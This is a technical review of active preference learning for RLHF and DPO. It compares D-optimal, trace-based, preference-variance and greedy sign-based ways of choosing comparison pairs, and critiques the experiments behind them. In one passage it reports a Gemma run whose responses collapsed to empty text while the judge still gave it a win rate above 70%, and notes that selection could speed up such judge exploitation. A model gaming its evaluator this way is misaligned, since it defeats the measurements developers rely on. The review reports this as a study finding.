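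The two D-optimal methods did best with batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, and their results varied least between runs. They learned more per label when the batches were small, while the other methods showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. Frequent retraining is practical for a small network on stored features, but the recommendation doesn't account for the delays of human labelling.

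### Why this D-optimal batch can still repeat itself

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is intractable, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with the whole candidate pool and calculate how much the determinant would fall if one pair counted for slightly less. The batch consists of the pairs with the largest effect. Working out the derivative shows that this effect is proportional to

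p(1 − p) · ψᵀM⁻¹ψ,

where M is the information matrix of the whole pool.

This formula scores each pair separately, so it doesn't penalize repeats within the batch. Suppose the pool contains the driving queries a, b and d from the earlier sections, which are all about speed, and two copies of c, which is about distance. If all answers are equally likely, the scores are 0.37 for a, 0.30 for b, 0.33 for d and 0.50 for each copy of c. A batch of two would be both copies of c, with no query about speed. The exact determinant of that batch is zero, and the best batch is a and c.

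The shortcut gives some indirect protection against repetition. M⁻¹ is small in directions where the pool already has a lot of information, so pairs in crowded directions score lower, as the three speed queries do in the example. The past-aware version also accounts for earlier labels. With 64 weights and batches of at least 125, some repetition does little harm anyway. But these experiments support scoring pairs by Fisher information much more strongly than they support penalising similarity within a batch. Choosing the pairs one at a time by the exact determinant, as the greedy DPP algorithm does, would test the penalty itself.

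Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that two selection criteria, D-optimality and the related G-optimality, which targets the variance of predictions, do not suit the structure of preference learning. They report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

### Comparisons across prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the methods pair responses to different prompts. This raised the number of possible pairs among the 5,000 responses in a round from 22,500 to about 12.5 million, from which the program again sampled 20,000 candidates. Labels became more useful in most cases, whichever method chose the pairs, and the entropy method gained most. A likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards are often nearly the same response, whereas equally good responses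 to different prompts can differ in many ways.

People probably could not supply these labels reliably, since someone would have to decide whether a good explanation of a tax rule is better than a good birthday poem. A reward model can always rank the two, because it gives every response a score. But ordinary comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so they cannot teach the model how responses to different prompts compare. Its rankings across prompts may therefore be consistent without reflecting any human preference.

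Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one reward scale across prompts. They suggest this assumption is most plausible when the prompts are similar, such as two wordings of the same question. The gains across arbitrary prompts are best read as an upper limit on the gains human annotators could provide.

### A test in which random choice held its own

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about active selection. They trained language models by online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses, a judge labels selected pairs, and the model trains directly on the labels. Their active method has two stages:

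1. It keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain what to write. For M responses y to a prompt x, the measure is −(1/M) Σ log π(y | x), where π is the probability that the model writes y.
2. Among those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. A response's implicit reward depends on how much more likely it has become since training started.

Neither stage compares one selected pair with another, so the method has no diversity term. It might even make a batch less varied than random selection would, because the probability of a response falls with each added word, and the first measure, as written, therefore favours prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues credit random sampling with "cheap diversity" and list diversity-based methods among those they did not test, so their results are evidence against this uncertainty rule but not against diverse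 batches.

The experiments used 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each first trained to imitate the preferred responses in the data. Training then ran for 625 steps of 64 pairs, with four updates per sample, which suggests roughly 10,000 labels per run. The judges included the weak reward model DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork, the safety-oriented Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5.

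Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard tests, to catch models that please the judge while losing general ability. These are their averages over three runs for harmlessness, with two of the judges:

| Judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
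|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, Llama | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver, Qwen3 | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver, Gemma | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, Llama | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa, Qwen3 | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

Active selection has a higher win rate and a smaller loss of accuracy in five of the six rows. The large gaps come from unstable training, in which some of the runs with random selection collapsed and pulled the average down. Oh and colleagues describe the advantage as a niche benefit for fragile models. They mention only Gemma as an example, but Llama shows the same pattern with DeBERTa as the judge.

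The ranking reversed with stronger judges. With Skywork as the judge, Llama's win rate was 77.1% under random selection and 72.7% under active selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, every model had a higher win rate under random selection, although active selection preserved more accuracy. Random selection also remained competitive when GPT-5 judged the largest model.

Three runs are too few to show that two methods perform equally well. For Qwen3 with Beaver, the runs vary so much that the averages would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for significance. Even the 21-point gap for Gemma with Beaver is not statistically significant. The study makes a large and reliable advantage for this method unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

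The effect on computing time is clearer. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. When an AI judge supplies the labels, buying more of them would usually be cheaper than selecting them actively. If an expert spends half an hour on each comparison, three minutes of computing adds little. The 181-second figure applies only to this method. BAL-PM runs the large language model once, before the first round, and then works with stored features.

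### Prompts whose responses differ most

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, found a clearer benefit from selection, though they selected prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, the language model writes five responses, and a reward model predicts the probability p that a person would prefer one to another. The preference variance is the variance of p over all pairs of responses. As p averages ½, this is

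PVar = average of (p − ½)².

If half the responses to a prompt have a reward 3 points higher than the other half, PVar is about 0.10. If the difference is only 0.2 points, PVar is about 0.001. The paper gives "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a prompt with low variance, because most answers are alike. A request for help hacking a computer has high variance, since the model may refuse or comply.

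Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient, which determines how much the prompt can change the model, is at most a constant times the cube root of its PVar. Their proof separates the pairs whose p is within a distance c of ½ from the rest. The pairs within that range contribute at most an amount proportional to c, and the others make up at most PVar/c² of all pairs. Choosing c to balance these two bounds gives the cube root. In the example above, the limit on the gradient is about four times higher for the prompt with the larger variance.

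The theorem justifies dropping prompts with very low variance. It doesn't show that prompts with high variance produce large updates, because it gives only an upper limit on the size of an update, and the actual update can be much smaller.

To test the method, they trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half and the half with the lowest. In these runs the reward model also supplied the labels. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following instructions, after a correction for the length of responses:

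| Model and data | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The advantage over a random half ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The paper does not report how much these figures vary between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the random half never did better.

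Guo and colleagues also trained models on the original annotations in UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts. They describe these annotations as human, but GPT-4 produced them. A model trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for a model trained on all the prompts. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the figures were 30.3% and 28.8%.

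This is a striking result, but the experiment did not compare the selected data with a random 10% of the dataset. Many labels in the full dataset may add little or even do harm, so a small random sample might also have done well. The experiment shows that most of the data was unnecessary for this model, but not how much the selection contributed.

Like Oh and colleagues' method, preference variance has no diversity term, so the top 10% could in principle be mostly requests for dangerous help, which all test whether the model refuses.

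It also favours pairs whose answers are easy to predict, which have a low weight p(1 − p) in the information matrix. Because p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs from a prompt is exactly ¼ − PVar. The reward model is therefore most confident of the answers on the prompts with the highest preference variance. (These prompts may still carry a lot of information, because responses that differ greatly in reward tend to have a long ψ.) A reward model needs to learn what people prefer, so it benefits from uncertain answers. Favouring predictable pairs still makes sense for DPO, because the language model also needs clear examples of what to do and what to avoid, even when a reward model could have predicted the labels.

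### What could explain the disagreement

The pools differ in how much repeated or outdated material a selection rule can remove. Melo and colleagues' pool contained many pairs per post, and random selection kept drawing pairs from the same posts. Oh and colleagues had the current model write new responses throughout training, so a random draw probably contained fewer repeats and fewer outdated responses. Kirsch and colleagues similarly found, with images, that careful batch selection mattered most after they had deliberately filled the pool with near-copies. Guo and colleagues' table may show the same pattern, since selection helped more on Chatbot Arena, which consists of real users' conversations, than on UltraFeedback. The pattern is less consistent on their other measures.

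Oh and colleagues also point to the strength of modern models. A model that can already write good responses mainly has to learn which style people want, and almost any varied set of comparisons can teach it that. Their results only loosely support this explanation. Active selection prevented some collapses, but both Llama-3.2-3B and the smaller Gemma collapsed, and no model had more than seven billion parameters. Melo and colleagues found the same saving with models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, but their experiments used the language model only to supply features for predicting people's choices. Even if a strong model needs little help to write better responses, a reward model may still have much to learn about people's preferences.

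The choice of pairs within a prompt matters too. Oh and colleagues' second stage favors pairs with large differences in reward, as does Shen and colleagues' Maxdiff, which did worse than the D-optimal methods. Guo and colleagues tested a related rule that keeps the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. Selecting prompts by high preference variance did better than this rule in all six comparisons. In some of them, even the half of the prompts with the lowest variance did better than the rule on the length-corrected measure. Random selection may have compared well partly because the method it was tested against was weak.

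The choice of evaluator can reverse a ranking of selection methods. Melo and colleagues checked predictions against human labels, which are harder for a model to exploit than a judge's win rate. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma's responses shrank from an average of about 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Yet the model's win rate, as judged by Beaver, was above 70%. A selection method that makes training more effective could raise such a score by helping the model exploit the judge faster.

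Label noise affects some selection rules more than others. Mutual information gives a score of zero to a pair if every network in the ensemble predicts that either response is equally likely to be preferred. Melo and colleagues got much worse results when they replaced it with total uncertainty, which favours such pairs. A reward model used as the annotator can label a nearly tied pair the same way every time, so simulated labels make rules that select such pairs look better than they would with human labels. Simulated labels may also understate the benefit of Oh and colleagues' rule, which favours pairs with a large difference in reward, because people label those pairs most reliably.

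### How the budget changes the ranking

The size of the label budget also matters, because a selection rule can save labels only while there is something left to learn. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this by trying to recover the hidden values of 100 items from a simulated judge's comparisons. The judge compared two items at a time, made mistakes more often when their values were close, and could declare a tie.

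Swiss InfoGain was the best method when there were few comparisons. It works like a chess tournament in which each round pairs players of similar standing, but it chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p) and drops those whose result it can predict. With about 550 comparisons, its estimates correlated more closely with the true values than those from a full round robin, which used 4,950 comparisons and reached a correlation of about 0.96.

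Swiss InfoGain stops when no informative pairs remain, which happened on average after fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Repeated round robins needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake it, and the usual approach of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500. The choice of scheme therefore has a large effect at small budgets that nearly disappears at very large ones.

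These budgets do not translate directly to RLHF. With 15,000 comparisons, each item in the simulation is compared 300 times, whereas annotators usually see a given response only a few times. By that standard, even the largest preference datasets are small. But each simulated item is only a number, so comparing two items gives no information about similar ones. A reward model can generalize from one response to millions of others, which lets random selection catch up much sooner than one would expect from the number of comparisons per response.

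The simulation does not fully separate the effect of how pairs are chosen from the effect of how values are estimated. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested random pairs with Bradley–Terry, a simple count of wins and Elo ratings, but none of the methods they list fits Bradley–Terry to pairs from a Swiss tournament. Fitting it to the pairs that Swiss InfoGain selected would have shown how much the pairing alone contributed.

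With a small budget, Swiss InfoGain is the better choice only if there is time for many rounds. A round of 100 items contains 50 comparisons, so 550 comparisons take about 11 rounds, and each round has to wait for the results of the one before. With weekly annotation rounds, that would take about 11 weeks, while random pairs can all be sent to annotators on the first day.

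## Choosing every pair before any label is collected

A developer who has to send out all the comparisons on the first day can still choose them carefully, as long as the choice doesn't depend on any answers. Han and colleagues work out how to do this for a language model's first annotation round. They start from the fact that generating another response takes little compute, while every comparison takes an annotator's time. A developer could generate eight responses per prompt instead of two, which makes 28 possible pairs, and pay for labels only on the most useful ones.

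D-error measures how precisely the labels determine the reward weights. Han and colleagues instead choose pairs by how good the language model will be after training on them. In their analysis, they assume the developer trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### How DPO learns from comparisons

RLHF usually aims for a compromise. The trained model should write responses with a high reward, but it shouldn't move too far from the model it started as, the reference model π₀. The objective is

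J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving. If the reward r is known, the best model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and one has a reward 1 point higher. The best model then writes the higher-reward response 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 62% at β = 2.

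Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, used this formula in reverse. For any model π, it gives the reward for which π would be the best model, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses A and B answer the same prompt:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · [ log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) ]

DPO replaces w·ψ in the logistic model with this difference and adjusts π to maximize the probability of the annotators' answers. The developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

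### A distribution over pairs

Han and colleagues look for the best probability distribution over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, then draw n pairs from it independently. This avoids searching for the best set of n pairs, the kind of combinatorial search that makes the best DPP batch so hard to find. The remaining problem is convex, so a search cannot end at a solution that is only locally best, as the exchange algorithm in marketing can.

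Two matrices determine how good a distribution is. In a linear model, the first is

S = Σ qᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ,

where qᵢ is the probability of drawing pair i and ψᵢ is its feature difference. This is the information matrix per label from the marketing designs, without the factor p(1 − p). Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which keeps this factor between two fixed numbers, and they absorb it into the constants of their theorem.

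The second matrix, F, describes how much an error in each weight changes the trained model. In a linear model, it is the covariance of the features across the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If those responses vary widely in length but are equally polite, an error in the length weight changes their probabilities a lot, but an error in the politeness weight doesn't change them.

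The best distribution minimises

tr(F S⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S⁻¹ indicates how uncertain the weights will be, and F converts that uncertainty into damage to the trained model. Writing out the covariance gives another way to see it. The trace is half the average of ψᵀS⁻¹ψ over pairs of responses that the model would write to the same prompt. So the criterion favours labels that make the estimated reward difference between two typical responses precise.

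### Trace and determinant on queries a and c

Queries a and c from the driving example, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 0.8), show how the trace and the determinant differ. (This illustration is not from Han and colleagues' paper.) Suppose all answers are equally likely, and let q be the share of labels that goes to a, with the rest going to c. S is then a diagonal matrix with entries q and 0.64(1 − q).

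Its determinant is 0.64q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½, so D-error splits the labels evenly. Now suppose that errors in the first weight matter nine times as much as errors in the second. This would be the case if the features were uncorrelated and the model's responses had a standard deviation three times as large in the first feature as in the second. The trace criterion is then

9/q + 1/(0.64(1 − q)),

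and it is smallest when the shares of a and c are in the ratio 3 to 1.25.

| Criterion | Labels for a | Labels for c | Value of the weighted trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-error | 50% | 50% | 21.1 |
| A-error, which counts both weights equally | 44% | 56% | 23.1 |
| Trace with the first weight counted nine times | 71% | 29% | 18.1 |

The even split would need 17% more labels to reach the same weighted trace as the best design.

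The even split has the best D-error whatever the importance weights. The determinant of F S⁻¹ is the determinant of F divided by the determinant of S, so making one feature more important multiplies the determinant of F S⁻¹ by the same number for every design. The weighted trace, like D-error but unlike A-error, ranks designs the same way in any units, because a change of units changes F and S together.

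The choice between trace and determinant also arises when developers use preference labels to evaluate language models rather than train them. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) focuses on minimising a trace, which keeps the confidence interval of each estimated score short, and describes the determinant as the criterion for someone who cares about all the scores jointly.

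### Repetition within a draw

The trace criterion produces variety without any measure of distance, because each extra label in a direction reduces the trace by less than the one before. If we add queries b and d to the pool, the best distribution still gives all the labels to a and c. As with D-error, query d does no harm, though it is nearly the reverse of a.

A random draw may lack this variety, however. A developer who draws two pairs independently from the 71–29 distribution gets the same query twice 58% of the time. This hardly matters with a thousand labels, because the share going to a would rarely be more than three percentage points from 71%. But if the pool contains many pairs with practically the same ψ as a, the criterion does not determine how to divide the 71% among them, and the batch may include several. A developer could at least remove the random variation in the proportions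 by rounding each pair's expected number of labels to a whole number, as an algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does.

### What the two bounds establish

The proof that links the trace to the quality of the final model has three main steps:

1. The trained model's shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), equals β times the average KL divergence between the trained model and the best one. When the weights are off by a small vector Δ, this is approximately (β/2) ΔᵀFΔ.
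2. After n labels, the covariance of Δ is roughly proportional to S⁻¹/n.
3. Together, these make the expected shortfall roughly proportional to tr(F S⁻¹)/n.

Han and colleagues turn this into two bounds. The upper bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ and enough labels, the shortfall of a model trained with DPO is at most

C(δ) · tr(F S⁻¹) / n

The lower bound applies to any method that learns from labels drawn from the same distribution. The method's shortfall, averaged over a prior distribution of the true weights, is at least another constant times the average trace, divided by n. A better training method therefore cannot fully make up for a poor choice of pairs. Up to constants, halving the trace reduces the shortfall as much as doubling the number of labels.

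The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- The language model can represent the best policy exactly, and people's answers follow the logistic model.
- The scores that determine the model's response probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with its weights.
- For every prompt, the candidate responses differ in every direction of weight space that comparisons can reveal.
- The distribution over pairs covers every such direction.
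- For the upper bound, DPO would have a single best solution if it had unlimited data.
- For the lower bound, the prior is smooth and falls to zero at the edge of the possible weights.

The third assumption is quite demanding, although the paper calls it mild. Eight responses can differ in at most seven independent directions, so a model with 128 features would need at least 129 candidates for every prompt.

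The bounds match in that both contain the same trace, but their constants can differ greatly. For general models, C(δ) is proportional to the number of features divided by δ. With 128 features and δ = 0.05, that factor alone is 2,560. The proof for linear models avoids this factor by bounding the expected shortfall. The bounds therefore cannot show that a design with a 14% smaller trace leads to a better model. The approximations in the three steps are a better reason to believe that it does, since they become accurate when there are many labels and the candidates' rewards are close together.

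### Computing a design without knowing the reward

In general, F and S depend on the best model, which is unknown before the labels arrive. Han and colleagues substitute the reference model, which is reasonable because the KL penalty keeps the trained model near it. They prove that the trace of the resulting design is within a constant factor of the lowest possible trace, where the constant depends on how far the reference model is from the best one.

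The proof has a gap for neural networks. It assumes that every distribution covers all directions, but a distribution that always draws the same pair covers only one. The theorem should probably apply only to designs with some minimum coverage. Linear models don't have this problem because S doesn't depend on the weights.

In the language-model experiments, the computation works like this:

1. The reference model writes the candidate responses. The program stores the model's internal representation of the last token of each one and uses it as the response's features.
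2. A regression approximates the reference model's log-probabilities as a linear function of these features. The program uses the approximate probabilities to calculate F.
3. An optimiser called Frank–Wolfe finds the pair that would reduce the trace fastest, shifts some weight to it, recalculates, and repeats. A small constant on the diagonal of S keeps the matrix invertible.
4. The program draws the pairs to label, using the final weights as probabilities.

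Frank–Wolfe's recalculation in the third step helps diversity because giving weight to one copy of a pair lowers the score of the other. Shen and colleagues' D-optimal shortcut scores every pair only once, against the whole pool, so two copies of a good pair both keep their high scores.

Marketing researchers design surveys in a similar way, fixing all the questions in advance based on a starting guess. Using the reference model as the guess amounts to assuming that either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, because in DPO's formula the reference model implies a reward difference of zero between any two responses. A marketing design for zero weights makes the same assumption. The factor p(1 − p) is then ¼ for every pair, so leaving it out does not change the design.

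But Han and colleagues don't average over several possible guesses, as the Bayesian designs do. They use a prior only to prove the lower bound. Averaging the trace over several plausible rewards would be a natural extension, since training can raise the probability of responses that the reference model seldom writes.

Unlike the two DPP papers from robotics, this one explicitly builds on earlier work on designing comparisons. It cites a 2008 paper by Graßhoff and Schwabe on optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model, which showed that the best choice of pairs can depend strongly on the unknown values of the items. It does not cite the conjoint studies from marketing, so its connection to them is indirect, through the statistics of paired comparisons.

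### Simulations and language-model tests

Han and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that fit their assumptions. One simulation had a single set of responses, and the other had many prompts and a linear model. In both, they compared four ways of drawing pairs: the best design for the true reward, the design based on the reference model, uniform sampling, and sampling responses from the reference model. Developers use the last method when they generate two responses and label that pair.

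The design based on the reference model did almost as well as the one based on the true reward. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and sampling by probability did worst. A small calculation, again not from the paper, may explain why. Suppose the reference model writes one of three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Sampling by probability includes the rare response in about 3% of comparisons, while the design with the lowest trace includes it in about 20%. To reach the same trace as that design, sampling by probability needs about 1.7 times as many labels, and uniform sampling 1.5 times as many.

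The tests with language models used these pools and budgets:

| Test | Candidate pairs | Labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, choosing prompts | 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 175 | the first 175 pairs |
| IMDb, choosing responses | 175 prompts, 28 pairs each | 175, one per prompt | the first two responses to each prompt |
| Anthropic-HH | 160,800 existing pairs | 80,400 or 96,480 | the first pairs in the pool |

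In the IMDb tests, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the reward. They trained models with seven values of β, from 0.05 to 5, and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. Their method gave a better trade-off than the baselines over 30 runs for choosing prompts and 80 for choosing responses. The baselines amount to random choice here because each run used newly sampled prompts and responses.

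The theory requires the comparisons to cover every direction in the model's representation. GPT-2-large represents each token by 1,280 numbers, so 175 comparisons cannot do this. The method still worked, which is encouraging, but neither IMDb test tried the full proposal. In one, the design chose among prompts that had a single pair each, and in the other, every prompt got exactly one label. Only the simulation with many prompts let the design spread its labels freely over prompts and pairs.

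For the Anthropic-HH test, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on selected pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's responses to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses. The model trained on the selected pairs had a higher win rate than the baseline at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. The paper shows the win rates as bars but doesn't discuss the size of the gaps. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small gap could be due to chance. The paper describes repeated runs for IMDb but not for this test.

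The test has other weaknesses. The baseline used the first half of the pool, or the first 60%. Unless the pool was shuffled, that part could contain a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the whole, so a random sample would have been a safer baseline. The reference model had also already trained on the preferred responses from the entire pool. This favored neither method in training, but because the design depends on the reference model's probabilities, the design wasn't strictly independent of the labels.

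The budget also seems too large to test the design well. After the program reduced the features to 128 dimensions, an optimal distribution needed to weight at most 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs. About 90% of a sample of 80,400 different pairs must therefore come from outside such a design, and their selection depends on small weights left over from the approximate optimisation. A budget of 5,000 labels would have tested the criterion more directly.

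These tests support choosing pairs by an information criterion over choosing them without one. None of them includes a D-optimal design, so they don't show that the trace works better than the determinant.

### Whether every preference has to be right

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun also object to D-optimality, but their goal is for the learner to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. Once the sign of a reward difference is clear, the learner doesn't need to estimate its size precisely.

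Suppose the learner estimates a difference of 3 for one pair, with a margin of error of 1, and a difference of 0.2 for another, with a margin of 0.5. D-optimality and G-optimality are concerned only with the width of such intervals, so they would tend to favour the first pair. But its interval runs from 2 to 4, so its sign is already settled. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7. Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that selects the pair with the largest value of

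margin of error − |estimated difference|

This is −2 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule selects the second.

The savings can provably be large. Suppose d unrelated queries each have a true reward difference of 1, except for one with a small difference ε. A rule based on G-optimality keeps repeating all the queries about equally often until the sign of the hardest one is clear, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule drops each query once its sign is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. For 100 queries and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

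Near-ties take up most of the labels, although mistakes about them do little harm. Settling the sign of a difference of 0.1 takes roughly 1,500 answers to that one query, but a language model that confuses two almost equally good responses performs almost as well. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should do more than find the best response, because it might still confuse the second best with the third. That is a good reason to look beyond the best response, but it doesn't justify treating a tiny difference as just as important as a large one. The trace criterion seems preferable here because it weights errors by their effect on the trained model. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model.

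Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also needs some labels before it can be useful. Without any, every estimated difference is zero, and the rule selects the widest interval. In tests on Anthropic's data, they trained a linear reward model on stored features from Gemma 2. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, D-optimality and three other active methods. It also led to the best choices when the trained model picked one of eight responses to new prompts, as judged by two other reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

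Zhao and Jun ran a simulation with 100 queries, 40 of which had small reward differences that depended largely on the same direction. A rule that always selects the query closest to a tie used most of its labels on those 40, which gave little information about the rest. It did much worse than the other methods, even with 20,000 labels.

On Anthropic's data, D-optimality did well at first and fell behind only later, when the other methods could use the answers they had collected. This weakness matters less to a developer who chooses every pair in advance, because there are no later rounds.
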